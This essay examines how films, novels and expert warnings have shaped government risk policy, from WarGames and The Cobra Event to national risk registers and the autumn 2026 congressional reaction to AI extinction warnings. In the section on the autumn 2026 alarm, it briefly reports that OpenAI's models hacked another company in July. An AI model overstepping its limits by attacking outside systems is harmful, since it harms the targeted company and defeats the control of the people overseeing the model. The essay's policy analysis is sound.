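Experts had known about the danger for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, warned in 1967 that a skilled intruder could break into one part of a computer network and move through the rest. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, asked his superior not to impose a security requirement because the network was hard enough to build without one. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA* (2016) documents other early work on the problem, including the background to an official report that Ware led in 1970.

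Ware also advised the film's writers, who doubted that an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left a connection open. So the film brought Reagan an expert's warning that had been available for 16 years, rather than a hazard its writers had made up.

Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question led to the directive. It is weaker evidence that the government would have done nothing without the film, since officials already understood the problem and real intrusions were becoming more common. The directive also achieved less than the story suggests. It put the National Security Agency, a secretive intelligence agency, in charge of protecting computers throughout the country. Civil libertarians in Congress objected, and senior politicians paid little attention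 to the subject for about a dozen years.

The film's influence on Congress is harder to establish. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) says the film also led to a law against hacking, and that lawmakers saw clips of it at hearings. But the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on a computer crime bill, more than eight months before the film opened.

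Real break-ins also gave Congress reasons to act without the film. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Attacks on computers* mentions several days of hearings on computer enthusiasts, including the Milwaukee 414s, a group of young people who had broken into computers around the country. Members of the House introduced six computer crime bills in the same session. The film may have helped the bills get attention.

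Publicity about hackers could also lead officials to prepare only for intruders like the teenager in the film and overlook dishonest employees. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (April 1984) said that the media consistently focused on outside intruders, although the greatest threat came from people with authorized access.

### *The Cobra Event* and the drug stockpile

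Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event* describes an attack on New York with an engineered virus that makes its victims chew off their own fingers. President Bill Clinton read it, and in April 1998 he met scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism. According to the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in TIME, Clinton held the meeting because he had read the novel. That October he signed a budget with about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines.

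Clinton himself gave a longer list of reasons. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said he had been asking his staff to think about such threats for six years, so he had started well before Preston published the novel. He mentioned the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo and the size of the Soviet weapons programmes. He had also consulted experts, and the sources Preston gave for the novel seemed credible to him.

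The novel probably made an already worried president act sooner. The evidence for its influence is weaker than for that of *WarGames*, because we can't trace the decision to a single question and several recent attacks could also have prompted it.

Although Clinton had taken ideas from a novel, in the same interview he used science fiction as a reason to set a risk aside. The reporters asked whether genetic research might lead to weapons that targeted particular ethnic groups. He said that was a long way off, and that the research could be misused if taken to its "science fiction conclusion", but that its benefits were far greater for now.

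Critics thought he had chosen badly. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quotes C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses, who said there was "no way in hell" that Preston's virus would work. The magazine complained that the government wanted about $300 million to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, while tuberculosis had killed 3 million people in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million. Peters estimated that Ebola and similar viruses caused roughly 6,000 deaths a year.

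The comparison is a fair reason to ask whether the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. But deaths in an ordinary year are a poor measure of a rare disaster, and the money saved by cancelling the stockpile wouldn't necessarily have gone to malaria drugs. The government also didn't need to believe in Preston's virus to buy antibiotics. Officials used the stockpile after the anthrax letters of 2001, and in 2020 they were ordering 500 million masks for it.

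Clinton said he would be delighted if critics called him a kook in 20 years because nothing had happened. That is a generous attitude to criticism, but a president could use the same reasoning to defend any precaution, however wasteful.

Science-fiction writers have also made a remedy seem more plausible than it was. According to New America, a group that included the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle sent Reagan proposals for defending the country from space. Reagan used some of their language in his 1983 speech announcing a missile shield, later nicknamed "Star Wars". The government spent billions of dollars on it but had little success intercepting missiles. Because the writers advised Reagan's administration directly, the episode is better evidence of the influence of access to power than of the influence of novels.

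These cases are famous because something happened after a president watched a film or read a book, and nobody tells the stories in which nothing followed. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, says that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely examine it with observational data.

### How hazards get on to official lists

Governments also have routine ways to decide which hazards deserve attention. For each main hazard in Britain's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version they consider plausible after leaving out highly unlikely variations. They then estimate its likelihood and impact so that departments and emergency services can plan for it.

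This works as a minimum threshold and doesn't require a precedent. But officials still have to judge which variations are too unlikely to include, and focusing on one scenario can make them neglect others. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 criticized the government for relying too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic.

The scoring also makes it hard to distinguish a national disaster from the end of the world. In the 2023 register, the top score for deaths began at just over 1,000, and the lowest score for likelihood covered everything below 0.2%. Suppose one hazard has a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people and another has the same chance of killing all 69 million people in Britain. They would get the same scores for deaths and likelihood, although the expected deaths are two for the first and 69,000 for the second.

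The 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk, one that causes continuing problems and may make sudden emergencies worse. It gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. The register's chart of likelihood and impact left out chronic risks, so AI escaping human control had no scenario or score of its own. The register also covered only the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for other hazards, so it is poorly suited to assessing a danger that might arrive in ten years.

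In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could set back civilization worldwide or cause human extinction. The hazards it lists include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids (for which NASA already had a search programme) and threats from emerging technologies.

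RAND's 2024 assessment covered six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. RAND treated AI both as a danger in itself, including through a loss of human control, and as something that could make other catastrophes more likely. It stressed how uncertain the risk from AI was.

The American assessment classed AI as a global catastrophic risk, while the British register classed it as a background problem. Much of the difference comes from what each government asked. Officials who must plan for the next five years can produce a different list from analysts who must consider the end of civilization, even when both use the same evidence.

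An official list helps because someone must review it even when the subject is out of the news. It doesn't guarantee action, as Britain's poor preparation for a pandemic showed, but it can keep a hazard from losing official attention for a dozen years, as computer security did after 1984.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

American politicians had much less time to consider AI in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up shares in the company to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and put the risk above 10% within a decade, agreed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety reported that Hubinger still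 considered current models low-risk.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrower bill about data centres.

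On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown that month, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some Republicans in Congress were more suspicious of the companies than of the technology. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published on 23 September, Senator Ted Cruz said giant companies seemed to want the government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott said that when he was a governor, companies that asked for regulation had wanted to keep out competitors. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products.

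The senators' suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. That is a good reason to check who would benefit from a particular bill, but a commercial motive doesn't show that AI is safe. The suspicion also doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up money to issue the warning.

Trump's position then softened. On 29 September he and six companies signed voluntary commitments on AI. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had accepted some precautions, but not the prediction of extinction or the laws that many worried people wanted.

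### Evidence, speakers or publicity

New evidence doesn't explain the timing of the alarm very well. The most obvious new evidence came in July, when OpenAI's models hacked another company, but dozens of members of Congress made their calls only after Coxon's post in September. A claim about what developers believe set off the reaction, and surveys had already shown for years that many AI researchers thought extinction was possible. The July incident may still have made members more willing to believe the warning.

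The speaker's position explains the timing better. Coxon had worked at a leading company and made a sacrifice to leave, and current employees publicly agreed with him. This was good evidence that the concern was sincere, but weaker evidence that it was correct, because people in the same company may share mistaken assumptions.

Media coverage probably helped the warning spread so quickly, but it came at almost the same time as the employees' statements, so we can't separate their effects. None of these explanations accounts for the split between the parties, since Democrats and Republicans heard the same warnings from the same people and mostly responded differently. Political loyalties, attitudes to regulation and the approaching elections must have affected how members judged the warnings.

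Earlier polls show how hard it is to find the cause of such a change. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. Between the two polls, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT. The figure was still about 50% in 2025. To measure the effect of Coxon's warning, a pollster would need to ask the same question just before and just after 8 September, and preferably a separate question about extinction.

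People in Congress didn't have to believe the warning to support a response. Solender quotes a senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them. The Democrat still supported a special committee, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. A committee requires few resources, so it can be worth having even if the danger is unlikely. The remark about staff also shows that attention in Congress is limited by staff time, unlike the concern Hoes and Gilardi measured.

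Other people wanted much more costly measures. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case raises a problem similar to the one addressed by the European rules on hypothetical risks, though those rules don't apply to it. A company leader's warning may be enough to justify an investigation, but an order to stop the work needs stronger evidence that the danger is real and that stopping these five companies would reduce it.
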